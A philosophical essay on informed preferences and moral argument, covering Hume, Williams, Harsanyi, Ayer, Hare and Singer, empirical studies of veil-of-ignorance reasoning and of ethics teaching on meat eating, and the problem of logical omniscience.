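# Ideal reasoning and ideal information in accounts of a person's informed preferences

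## What are informed preferences?

A person's informed preferences are the preferences she would have if she were free of certain defects in her knowledge or thinking. Philosophers and economists use them to say what is good for someone, or what she has reason to do, in a way that starts from her own wants but allows that people sometimes want things by mistake. It is less clear which mistakes matter. False beliefs are the obvious candidate, but many writers add errors in reasoning, failures to imagine what an option would be like, or inconsistent attitudes.

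A much-used example comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. He feels some pull towards yes, because if the man does drink, his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain his action as something he did for a reason. But Williams concludes that the man merely thinks he has a reason, since this is the natural thing to say and it is very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol. On his view, a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong that the action would serve it. He grants that the man who drinks is acting rationally relative to what he believes.

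The man's actual preference is to drink what is in the bottle, and his informed preference is to leave it alone. If he wants the gin and tonic for its own sake, that desire is intrinsic. His desire for the contents of this bottle is instrumental, because he wants them only as a means to the drink. When he learns that the bottle contains petrol, he loses the instrumental desire but keeps the intrinsic one. A factual-style mistake is a false non-moral belief that someone can correct without changing the person's intrinsic desires.

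The economist John Harsanyi gives a medical case with the same structure. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, a man called Ron has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron prefers medicine B because he thinks it is the best, when it would do nothing for his type of pneumonia. Harsanyi calls this a mistaken preference, because it disagrees with what Ron would prefer if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. We can observe choices but not informed preferences, which are preferences under conditions that do not hold. Harsanyi accepts this and calls informed preferences theoretical constructs.

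Information can also change intrinsic desires, although whether it does depends on how the particular person reacts. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the view that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, describes someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for itself, so his desire is intrinsic, but he would probably lose it if he knew what the pie would do to him. Heathwood thinks that one can handle this case without any idealizing, because eating the pie is good in itself for this man and the harm lies in the many other desires that his illness will frustrate. A person may also lack an experience without having any false belief. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines having no desire to taste pineapple when he would love it if he tried it.

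### Hume's two ways

David Hume gives the shortest list of what reason can correct in a desire. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that a passion (his word for both desires and emotions) does not represent anything. Anger, like thirst, is a state a person is in, and it is not a copy of something else that it could get wrong. An idea contradicts truth only when it does not match the thing it represents, so a judgment that accompanies a passion can contradict truth or reason, but the passion itself cannot.

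That leaves two ways in which a passion can count as unreasonable. It may rest on the false supposition that something exists, or the person acting on it may choose means that are insufficient for the end because she has misjudged causes and effects. Hume gives the example of a fruit that he desires for its excellent taste. If someone convinces him that he is wrong about the taste, he stops longing for it. The petrol case is unreasonable in both ways, because there is no gin in the bottle and drinking from it is not a way to get a gin and tonic.

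Hume gives reason no role beyond these two points. He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger, and even when a correction has an effect, he insists that the judgment, not the passion, was unreasonable.

Hume's list has at least two gaps. Take a man who wants to be home with his children every evening and also wants a promotion that will keep him at the office until nine. He knows the hours and wants both things for their own sake. He has no false beliefs and has chosen no bad means, so nothing on the list applies to his conflict. Hume also says outright that there is nothing unreasonable in preferring one's own acknowledged lesser good to one's greater. Williams gives deliberation a much larger role. A person can work out how to combine her aims, for instance by pursuing one before the other. If they can't be combined, she can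 consider which matters most to her. She can also decide what would satisfy a vague aim, such as what would make an evening entertaining.

The other gap concerns consequences of a person's beliefs that the person has not noticed. Imagine a restaurant owner who believes that workers should never bear losses they could not have prevented. When customers leave without paying, she takes the money out of the waiter's wages. She knows that the waiter could not have stopped them and exactly what the deduction costs him, but she has never compared the practice with her principle. Hume allows abstract reasoning to influence action only through judgments about causes and effects, as when a merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debt. The owner has made no mistake of that kind, since her arithmetic is correct and the deductions do recover the money. One could reply that she falsely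 believes her practice is consistent with her principle. That reply extends "information" to include what follows from things she already believes, and it needs a separate argument.

Harsanyi presents his model as a modification of Hume's, and it gives facts a larger role. He holds that reason can help people find ends worth pursuing, as well as means, by showing which attractive features their options have. Someone choosing between two concerts, for example, needs to know which has the better music and which would teach her more. But Harsanyi holds that once all the factual assumptions are in place, her psychological drives determine the direction of her preferences.

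### Four idealizing conditions

An idealizing condition is one of the improvements by which an account gets from actual to informed preferences. Four of them recur.

Full information requires the person to have all relevant true non-moral beliefs and no false ones. This is enough to save the man with the petrol. The condition is limited to non-moral beliefs because, if the facts given to the restaurant owner included "docking his wages is wrong", we would be giving her the answer and would not learn what she would come to prefer by herself.

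A person is logically competent if she correctly infers the consequences of what she accepts. If the owner were logically competent, she would see that her principle forbids her practice.

The vivid imagination condition requires a person to imagine what each option would be like, as well as know facts about it. Williams describes someone who thinks he has reason to promote some development because he has not imagined fully enough what it would be like. Once he gets a more concrete sense of it, perhaps with other people's help, he no longer wants it.

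Coherence is the condition that a person's beliefs, preferences and principles fit together. It comes in degrees, from the mere absence of conflict to a single unified outlook. Logical competence does not guarantee coherence, though the two are easy to confuse. A perfectly competent reasoner could see that her principle and her practice conflict and still keep both, which coherence rules out.

Tyndal, in *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities*, divides idealization more coarsely, into an information component and a rationality component, and shows how easily writers shift from one to the other. His example comes from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. A man has no reason to cross a bridge that looks unsafe. If he were a civil engineer who had just finished a study showing that the bridge is much safer than it looks, he would have a reason to cross. Gaus treats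 the case as one about how much reasoning we can expect of people, but Tyndal points out that the man's reason to cross comes mainly from the new facts about the bridge.

Gaus says the man on the bank has a "sound deliberative route" to the conclusion not to cross. In Gaus's usage, a route can be sound even if better information would overturn its conclusion. The phrase also suits Williams's idea, but Williams needs a stricter sense of it. The deliberation must begin from motives the person already has, depend on no false belief, and end in a motive to act. In this sense, the man with the petrol has no sound route to drinking it, however well he reasons from his belief about the bottle.

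### What six authors require

The writers in the table below addressed different questions. Sidgwick, Harsanyi and Railton defined a person's good or utility, Brandt defined rational desire, and Williams and Smith wrote about reasons for action. Sobel treats accounts of a person's good and accounts of reasons for action as comparable, and they are comparable for the purpose of seeing what each writer idealizes.

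Henry Sidgwick's formula, as Heathwood quotes it, identifies a person's good with what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. Heathwood adds that Sidgwick did not finally endorse this sort of view. In work that predates the paper with the pneumonia case, Harsanyi contrasted a person's manifest preferences with his "true preferences", which are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned as carefully as possible, and were in the frame of mind best suited to rational choice.

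The wording of Richard Brandt's and Peter Railton's accounts here comes from Loeb (1995). Brandt counts desires as rational if they would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". He calls this process cognitive psychotherapy, and it includes representing the facts to oneself vividly and repeatedly. The facts are "all available relevant information", a phrase that Brandt gives its own definition, as Velleman (1988) notes. Railton's idealized person is "fully and vividly informed" about himself and his circumstances and free of "cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* (Hills 2008) gives Michael Smith's conditions as having no false beliefs, having all relevant true beliefs, and deliberating correctly, which includes trying to make one's desires more coherent and unified.

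| Author | Full information | Logical competence | Vivid imagination | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick (in Heathwood) | Yes, about what getting the desired thing would be like | Not in the formula | Yes: the forecast is emotional too | Not in the formula |
| Harsanyi ("true preferences") | Yes | Yes: the greatest possible care | Not named | Not in the definition; he assumes consistent preferences elsewhere |
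| Brandt (in Loeb) | All available relevant information | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Railton (in Loeb) | Yes | Yes: no cognitive error | Yes | Only between ends and means |
| Williams | No false beliefs; some missing facts | Yes, as part of deliberation | Deliberation can include it | Deliberation can settle conflicts; no demand for unity |
| Smith (in Hills) | Yes | Yes: correct deliberation | Not in Hills's summary | Yes: a unified set of desires |

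Every account in the table requires better information, though not always the same amount. Smith reads Williams as requiring all relevant true beliefs. Hills doubts this, with some reason. Williams says that a person can be unaware of a reason he has because he doesn't know some fact, but only if the fact's relevance is "fairly close and immediate". Otherwise, on his view, we can say only that the person would have a reason if he knew the fact.

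The accounts agree less about logic than the table's logic column suggests. "Cognitive error" and "correct deliberation" are broad phrases, and it is unclear whether the restaurant owner commits a cognitive error or has just never thought about something. Harsanyi's earlier definition names careful reasoning as a separate requirement, while his later one asks only for "full use" of the information. He then describes informed preferences as actual preferences freed from the effects of factual errors. On that description, it is hard to say whether the owner's preference for docking wages is mistaken at all. Only Smith makes coherence a separate requirement.

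### Idealization as a procedure

We can think of all these accounts as procedures that start with a person's actual attitudes and change them by applying idealizing conditions. Williams calls the starting attitudes the person's subjective motivational set, which includes her habits of evaluation, patterns of emotional reaction, loyalties and projects as well as her desires. The idealizing conditions add some elements to this set and remove others.

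A person's informed preferences depend heavily on the motivations they start with. Williams illustrates this with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If deliberating from his motivational set would not lead him to want to enlist, then for Williams the family's claim that there is a reason for Owen to join can be true only in some other sense, which Williams doubts anyone can defend. Someone with the same information and a love of family tradition might want to enlist.

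Authors also differ on how much to idealize a person's reasoning and information, and on how to interpret the resulting preferences. According to Tyndal, Gaus prefers a moderate idealization because a flawless reasoner with perfect information may end up with reasons that the actual person could never reach. In an example of James Griffin's that Heathwood discusses, a fully informed Griffin might want caviar, but giving it to the actual Griffin, who has not acquired the taste, would not benefit him. Railton's definition avoids this problem because it is based on what the informed person would want his actual self to want or pursue.

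Harsanyi makes two further exclusions that are not part of the four conditions. He excludes spurious preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. When he adds up preferences to judge what is best for society, he also leaves out sadism, envy and malice, even if they are among a person's true preferences. This second exclusion is a moral one and does not imply that the sadist has made an error.

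This picture raises two questions. The first is which conditions the procedure should include. Each condition can move the result further from what the person now wants, so anyone who adds one should give a reason to think the result still represents her.

The other question is whether removing an inconsistency is like removing a false belief. An inconsistency is a set of attitudes that cannot all be true, or cannot all be satisfied or complied with, given the facts. A person repairs it by giving up or amending at least one of them. When someone tells the drinker about the petrol, he has one truth to accept about the bottle, and he still wants gin. The restaurant owner can repair her inconsistency in more than one way. She can stop docking wages, or she can decide that her principle was too sweeping and that some losses come with the job. She already knew all the facts about the waiter, and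 they do not determine which repair she should make.

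## How can a moral argument work without adding a fact?

The restaurant owner who docks her waiter's wages already knows every relevant fact about the waiter, so anyone who wants to change her mind will have to do it without giving her new facts. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), A. J. Ayer seems to say that this is impossible. He claims that people never really argue about values, only about facts.

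Ayer thought that moral sentences express feelings and state nothing. On his account, if you tell a thief that he acted wrongly in stealing some money, you state only that he stole it, but in a tone of horror. G. E. Moore had objected to a related theory, on which people who make moral claims are reporting their own feelings. If one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, both reports can be true, so the two have nothing to argue about. But people do argue about such things. Ayer accepted that the objection applied to his theory too, and he replied that these arguments are about facts, not value. When we try to win someone over on a moral question, he says, we tell him that he has misread the agent's motive, misjudged the effects of the action or missed something special about the circumstances. We hope that once he has the facts straight he will feel as we do. He usually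 does, because most of the people we argue with had the same moral education as us. If he accepts all the facts and still disagrees, we give up on argument and resort to abuse.

Many moral arguments do work by adding a fact. Two colleagues who disagree about whether a manager was cruel to sack a man may agree once one of them learns that the man had been stealing.

But Ayer allows more than his slogan suggests. If a person disapproves of every action of some type, he says, we can show her that a particular action belongs to that type, and then she must condemn it to be consistent. He also challenges doubters to invent a moral argument that doesn't reduce to an empirical matter or "a question of logic". So on Ayer's considered view, we can argue with the restaurant owner from her own principle. He says that whether an action belongs to the type is a plain question of fact. The owner would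 answer that question correctly if asked, but she has never considered it.

Ayer can talk about consistency even though he denies that moral sentences are true or false, because attitudes can conflict without being true or false. For example, if the owner forbids all deductions for losses that workers could not prevent, and then orders such a deduction, her staff cannot obey both instructions.

Ayer rules out argument about moral principles themselves, which he says we merely praise or condemn in the light of our own feelings. This is harder to accept, since people regularly talk someone out of a principle by appealing to other things that person values.

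### Ana's four beliefs

Suppose that a woman called Ana accepts all of the following:

- (A) One must give up €4,000 if that is what it takes to save a child in front of one.
- (B) Distance makes no moral difference.
- (F) A certain charity saves a child for €4,000.
- (C) She is not required to give the charity €4,000.

A, B and F together contradict C. A implies that Ana would have to pay €4,000 to save a child in front of her, and B implies that she would have to pay just as much if the child were far away. Since she can save a distant child by giving €4,000 to the charity (F), she is required to give it, contrary to C. The example assumes that she has the money and sees no other relevant difference between the two rescues, such as how many other people could help. The sum is stipulated, not estimated from what any real charity achieves.

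Ana knew F all along. Her brother accepts A, B and C but falsely believes that the charity squanders its money. Someone can correct him by showing him the charity's results, but there is no similar fact to show Ana. She thinks of A when she imagines an emergency and of F when the charity's leaflet arrives, and she has never thought about them together. An argument can lead her to do so, but it doesn't determine which of the four beliefs she should drop.

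The example is modeled on one in Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). If Singer passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning, he ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. He treats the case as an application of a general principle. The stronger version, quoted in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, requires us to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of "comparable moral importance". The weaker version requires this only when we would sacrifice nothing morally significant. Singer warns that even the weaker version is more controversial than it looks, because it applies regardless of distance and would fundamentally change our lives if we acted on it.

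Singer's readers can resist his argument by rejecting its general principle about preventing bad things as too demanding. That reply isn't available to Ana, because she never accepted such a principle. She holds only a judgment about one kind of rescue at one price, and B extends that judgment to the charity. Singer writes in *Outsiders* (2004) that, as far as he knows, nobody has disputed his claim that distance in itself makes no difference. He grants that distance can make us less certain that our help will reach the right person, which may affect what we ought to do, but F removes that uncertainty for Ana.

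### Four forms of argument

A landlord thinks that nobody may enter another person's home without asking, but he lets himself into his tenants' flats to read the meters. He knows that the flats are their homes and that he doesn't ask. Someone who points this out is showing him that his own principle, together with what he already knows, implies that he should stop. Ayer describes moral arguments of this form.

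Other arguments start from cases and need no principle. A teacher gives one student extra time for an essay because his grandmother has died, but refuses it to another whose grandfather has died. A colleague makes an argument from parity by asking her what the difference is. The teacher can answer by naming a difference that matters or by changing one of her decisions. There is no contradiction in helping one student and not the other, so the colleague also needs the premise that the two cases are alike in every way that matters. If the teacher replies that the second student has already had three extensions, they can check the records to see whether that is true. But whether it matters is a question of value, which doesn't reduce to fact or logic in the way that Ayer's challenge demands. Ayer could answer that the argument works only if the two of them already agree about what matters. He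 would be right, but they would still be arguing about a question of value.

Ana's case is a parity argument in which she has already given up the most obvious reply. Most people would first cite distance as the difference between the child in front of her and the child the charity would save, but B rules that out.

A counterexample can use a judgment about a case to overturn a principle. A man might believe that one must always keep a promise. A friend asks what he would do if he had promised to meet someone for lunch and on the way came across a car crash with nobody else there to help. He is sure that he should stop. He has always known that such accidents happen, so he has learned nothing about the world, but he now has to abandon his principle or add an exception. As in the landlord's case, a principle, a known fact and a judgment about a case conflict. The landlord gives up his judgment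 that he may walk in, while this man gives up his principle. The cases differ in entrenchment, which is how reluctant a person is to give up one attitude compared with others. Counterexamples are the clearest exception to Ayer's claim that we cannot argue about principles.

Another kind of moral argument asks a person to change standpoint. A man practises the drums at eleven at night, though he knows that the wall is thin and that his neighbour gets up at five. She asks him how he would like it. She has told him nothing new, but he may find that he would never put up with this from anyone else. Her question is partly a parity argument, which compares the real situation with one in which the two have swapped places. It may also work by making him imagine her nights, in which case a good story might have the same effect.

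### Reasoning from case to case

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have built a general theory of what they call moral consistency reasoning, which is based on parity. A person notices that she has reacted differently to two cases and can find no difference between them that she thinks matters morally. She then changes one of her reactions or looks harder for a difference. Campbell and Kumar offer this as an account of both how people deal with such conflicts and how they should. Their theory puts less emphasis on general principles than reflective equilibrium, the method associated with John Rawls, in which people adjust principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other. For example, the teacher with the two bereaved students can see that something is wrong without having a principle about extensions.

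Reactions to different cases are not usually logically inconsistent, so the theory needs an explanation of why anyone should care when they don't match. A stubborn person could always say that the cases differ because this one concerns her and the other concerned someone else, and no rule of logic forbids that. But if everyone in a group did this, nobody could use a judgment about one case to settle another, and consistency reasoning would no longer help the group coordinate.

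The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* presents the theory as an optimistic response to the idea that people have two ways of processing moral cases, one fast and emotional, the other slow and deliberate. Consistency reasoning would help people cope when the two give conflicting answers. But the entry also reports that people's judgments about imagined cases, even those of professional philosophers, change with arbitrary factors such as the order in which they read the cases. This is a problem for arguments from parity. If someone judges case two harshly only because she read case one first, she may make her judgments consistent by changing a sound judgment to match the one caused by the reading order.

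### Hare's creditor and the fanatic

R. M. Hare tried to find out how much a moral argument can establish using only the meaning of "ought" and what a person already wants. In his example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), a creditor wants to send his debtor to prison, which the law allows. But the creditor himself owes money to a third man, who could do the same to him. He asks himself whether he ought to send his debtor to prison.

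Hare thought that "ought" has two logical features. Ought-judgments are universalizable: anyone who makes one about a situation must make the same judgment about every other situation that is like it in the relevant respects. They are also prescriptive, which means that a person who sincerely accepts one is willing for people to act on it. The creditor's thinking then goes like this:

1. I ought to send my debtor to prison.
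2. So anyone in my position ought to send his debtor to prison.
3. So my own creditor ought to send me to prison.
4. So let him send me to prison.

The creditor can't accept the last line, because he badly wants to stay out of prison. Since the last line follows from the first line, he has to withdraw the first line. He can still have his debtor locked up, but he can't claim that he ought to.

Hare lists four ingredients in this argument: facts, logic, inclination and imagination. The facts are who owes money to whom and what the law permits. The logic consists of the two features of "ought". The inclination is the creditor's wish to stay out of prison. Imagination matters most when the creditor has no debts of his own, because he then has to suppose himself in his debtor's place and take the prospect of prison as seriously as if it were real. The argument fails if any of the four is missing.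 Only the facts are information, and the creditor has all of them before the argument begins.

Hare's account of the logic is open to challenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* praises his attempt to unite freedom with reason, but says that posterity is "unlikely to ratify the logical validity of his theory". For example, the step from line 3 to line 4 looks weak. A convicted man can believe that the judge ought to sentence him and still hope that she won't. Hare could reply that the man is not using "ought" in its full sense, but then it is less clear that the creditor must use it in that sense either.

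Hare himself said that the argument fails on a person he calls the fanatic, even if the logic is sound. A Nazi believes that Jews should die. When someone asks him to suppose that he turns out to be Jewish, he answers that he should then die too. Nothing in the argument shows that he has made a logical mistake, and he may have imagined his own death vividly. He is prepared to sacrifice everyone's interests, including his own, to an ideal. Hare thought that such people were rare and that most Nazis would have given up their view if they had thought it through in this way.

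So logic and imagination change a person's mind only if he starts with something that conflicts with his conclusion. The creditor's fear of prison does this, but the fanatic has nothing strong enough. Williams similarly says that Owen Wingrave has no reason to enlist unless something in his own motivations supports enlisting. In Ana's case, the equivalent of the fanatic would be a woman who hears the argument and calmly says she needn't save the child in front of her either. She would have removed the inconsistency, and nothing in B or F would count against her.

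### Testing a change of standpoint

Rawls proposed finding fair principles of government by imagining people who choose them behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in society they will have. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested this device on specific moral dilemmas in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. They then answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had not done the exercise.

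The careers website The Ladders describes one dilemma in which participants decided whether to take a hospital patient off oxygen to save nine others. Those who had done the veil exercise chose to save the nine significantly more often and rated that choice as more moral.

New information does not explain this well, because the exercise adds no facts about the hospital's situation. It invites people to work out that they would have a nine-in-ten chance of being among the nine, but that follows from numbers they already had. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to impartial thinking. They report that it does not come from this kind of calculation, from participants sticking to their first answer, or from taking other people's perspectives in general.

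*Moral Decision Making*, a critical review by Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), connects research on the veil of ignorance with how easily a decision-maker can access the perspectives of the people affected. If this access explains the veil's effect, the exercise is closer to vivid imagination than to logic. Huang and colleagues' finding about perspective-taking counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

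The experiment doesn't show that the participants who changed their answers had been inconsistent before. Someone can prefer, from behind the veil, that the hospital save the nine, and still think it wrong to take oxygen away from a patient who is using it. Their views would be contradictory, like Ana's, only if they also believed that what they would want behind the veil settles what is right.

The bias that the veil is meant to correct is easier to identify when people have something to gain. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people whether doctors who are short of ventilators should favour younger patients. For the veil exercise, participants chose a policy as if they could turn out to be either young or old. In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 people, the exercise moved preferences towards saving the young, and it reversed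 the opposition of older participants. To do the exercise, participants had to set aside their own age, which they knew. The veil therefore fits awkwardly with full information, which never involves ignoring anything relevant. Calling a person's age irrelevant to which policy is fair would be a moral judgment about which facts to count.

People may also reverse a choice they made behind the veil once they see how it disadvantages them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes experiments in which participants chose between two principles for how an AI system should distribute its help in a group, one favouring the worse-off members and the other maximizing the total. The researchers then changed people's positions, so that some who had received help under their chosen principle would now lose it. Among these people, those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely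 than the control group to repeat their choice in three studies, with odds 8.6, 3.8 and 3.3 times as high. The researchers detected no difference in a fourth study.

### Testing an argument in the classroom

A week of ordinary teaching is closer to the way most people meet moral arguments. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, with 1,332 enrolled students. For one week, about half the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch an optional film with footage from factory farms. The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought on campus. They analyzed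 all purchases, then separately those of at least $4.99, which excluded most snacks and drinks.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated their test in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) with 730 students, all of whom read and discussed Rachels. This time about half of them saw the film in class. The comparison group was 226 students who were not taking any of the courses.

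| Study and group | Purchases with meat, before and after | Same, purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2020, charity (control) | 27.9% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 51.9% |
| 2020, meat ethics | 28.1% → 24.8% | 51.6% → 45.3% |
| 2023, comparison | 30.7% → 30.4% | 52.0% → 53.0% |
| 2023, meat ethics with film | 29.6% → 20.9% | 51.4% → 36.7% |
| 2023, meat ethics without film | 29.8% → 25.1% | 50.0% → 46.8% |

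Opinions also changed. In the first study, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. In the second study, agreement rose from 37% before the teaching to 54% afterwards.

Both studies have weaknesses. In 2020 the researchers also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Only a third of the students used them, and 10% of each group chose a meatless option, so the voucher data showed no effect. In 2023 the researchers had receipts for just 113 of the students they taught. The drop in the group that saw no film barely reached statistical significance across all purchases (p = .047) and was not detectable in larger purchases.

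The follow-up shows that the film can't account for the change in opinion, since agreement rose at least as much in the groups that didn't see it. The example of vegetarian teachers can't explain the whole effect either. Every teaching assistant who led a meat discussion in 2020 was a vegetarian, but most in 2023 were not, and their students cut back on meat too.

New information remains a possible cause. Rachels argues that modern meat production makes animals suffer a great deal and that our enjoyment of the taste does not justify this suffering. The first premise is factual, and some students may not have known how bad the conditions are. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think most students had already met arguments for vegetarianism, but they accept that merely mentioning facts about meat production might have changed what students bought. Neither study had a group that learned the facts without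 reading the argument.

The closest thing to such a group is in an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe in the follow-up. Economics students at Occidental College heard a talk about the effects of meat production on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. The share of their lunches and dinners that contained meat fell from about 58% to 54%, but had roughly returned to its old level by the end of the year. If a talk made up largely of facts can do this, a similar drop after reading Rachels is not good evidence that his moral premise caused it.

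Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer disagree about the cause. Scientific American reports that after the first study Schwitzgebel suspected social influence most, then the film, and rational argument least. Cokelet and Singer thought reason might play a bigger part. Schwitzgebel's doubts fit a finding from the 2020 study, in which students who thought eating factory-farmed meat is unethical bought only slightly less meat than those who didn't (r = −0.13). If the argument had worked mainly by changing their moral beliefs, one would expect a closer link.

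The control group in 2020 read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save the life of someone in poverty. Ana faces very nearly the same argument. Students who read the article were no more likely than the meat group to call luxury spending unethical. They also agreed less that they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries, averaging −0.33 against the meat group's 0.04 on a scale from −3 to +3. The paper suggests that the students may have reacted against the challenge. They may also have seen more vividly what they would have to give up, or begun to count more things as luxuries, since Singer includes restaurant meals.

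## Does full information include everything that follows from it?

Ana learns nothing new about the charity from the argument that troubles her. Other arguments have only factual premises, and their conclusions are facts that a person can overlook. For example, a woman is thinking of borrowing €10,000 for a new kitchen. She knows that the loan carries 20% compound interest a year and that she will repay nothing for ten years. She plans to clear the debt at the end with a savings policy that will pay her €40,000, but she has never worked out what she will owe. The debt grows by a fifth each year, so after ten years it will be €10,000 × 1.2¹⁰, or about €61,900. Once she does the sum, she no longer wants the loan.

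She still wants a new kitchen, so she has lost only an instrumental desire, like the man who discovers that his gin is petrol. But he had to learn something about the bottle, while she worked out her answer from things she already knew. Whether she had full information all along depends on whether information includes everything that follows from it.

### Information as ruling out possibilities

On one widely used model, she did have it. The model treats information as whatever rules out possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. The more someone knows, the fewer worlds remain open for her.

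Suppose the borrower asks about a different loan. She doesn't know whether the rate is fixed, whether there is a fee for early repayment, or whether the lender may sell the debt. Each question has two possible answers, and the answers are independent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds.

| What happens | Worlds still open |
|---|---|
| She has not asked anything yet | 8 |
| She learns that the rate is fixed | 4 |
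| She learns that all this lender's fixed-rate loans carry the fee | 2 |
| She infers that this loan carries the fee | 2 |

The second thing she learns removes the two remaining worlds in which there is no fee. She would pay the fee in both worlds that are left, which differ only in whether the lender may sell the debt. Her inference is valid, but it removes no further worlds.

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, usually relies on this picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, a person typically counts as knowing something in this logic if it is true in every world that her current information leaves open. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, made a similar idea his basic assumption in 1969, writing that to ascribe an attitude such as knowledge to someone is to divide the possible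 worlds into those that fit the attitude and those that don't.

If someone's premises are true in every open world, so is everything that follows from them, and the model therefore implies that she knows all of it. This is the problem of logical omniscience. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two failings that the model rules out. Ordinary thinkers don't know every necessary truth, so they are not logically omniscient, and they don't know everything that follows from their beliefs, so they are not deductively omniscient.

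In every possible world where the borrower takes the €10,000 on these terms and repays nothing, she owes more than €40,000 after ten years. On the model, then, she knew from the start that her savings policy would not cover the debt. That makes it hard to explain why she wanted the loan, or why doing the sum changed her mind.

A defender of the model could say that she was really ignorant about words or symbols. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives an example where this explanation works. Walking in a T-shirt, he knows it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, so what he doesn't know is how the Fahrenheit scale works.

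Schwarz denies that this covers every case. He explained to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 whenever the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number *ab* is 10*a* + *b*, which equals 9*a* + (*a* + *b*), and 9*a* is divisible by 3. She could not have said of any step that she hadn't known it. He also imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. Someone could take him through the opponent's moves one by one, and he would already know that each was possible. In his view, people in such cases have the information but have not put it into a form they can act on. He calls this a problem of access, not ignorance. The borrower seems to have the same problem, since she knows what compound interest is.

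### Beliefs in fragments

In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis uses himself as an example of someone who had information without putting it together. He used to believe that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, but the third put them at most 20 degrees apart.

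Lewis says that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. He never believed the contradiction, because no single fragment contained all three beliefs. When he brought the fragments together, he changed his mind at once and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

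On this account, deduction combines premises that a person has kept apart. The account fits Ana well, since she thinks about rescues and about the charity on different occasions. It fits the borrower less well, because she can think of the amount, the rate and the ten years together and still have no idea of the total. Schwarz similarly complains that no fragmentation model he knows of explains why a typical chess player can combine two or three facts and act on the result but fails with seven or eight.

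Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, offer a more detailed version that breaks thinking into steps. In their opening example, Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a very hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Obviously he may look at it. But standard decision theory treats Watson as certain of every logical truth, including the answer, so even the tiny effort of looking would be wasted.

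Dropping the demand that Watson's confidence in different statements fit together would be too permissive, because he could then be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Requiring him to respect only obvious implications would be better, but Elga and Rayo show that this doesn't work as long as he has a single set of degrees of confidence. Suppose that A obviously implies B and B obviously implies C. He must be at least as confident of B as of A, and at least as confident of C as of B. So he must be at least as confident of C as of A, even if nobody would notice the connection between A and C. Longer chains of obvious steps lead to conclusions that are not obvious at all, as in the borrower's sum, which takes ten easy multiplications.

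Elga and Rayo therefore give each person several sets of degrees of confidence, each for a different condition. They compare two people trying to complete an English word that ends in "MT". Both can spell "dreamt" and would say yes if asked whether it is a word ending in those letters, but only one thinks of it when she tries to complete the word. The other has the information for some purposes but not for this one. On their account, a logically competent person has access to the obvious connections between the sentences she is attending to. When she turns to other sentences, she gains access to the connections between those and keeps what she has already worked out.

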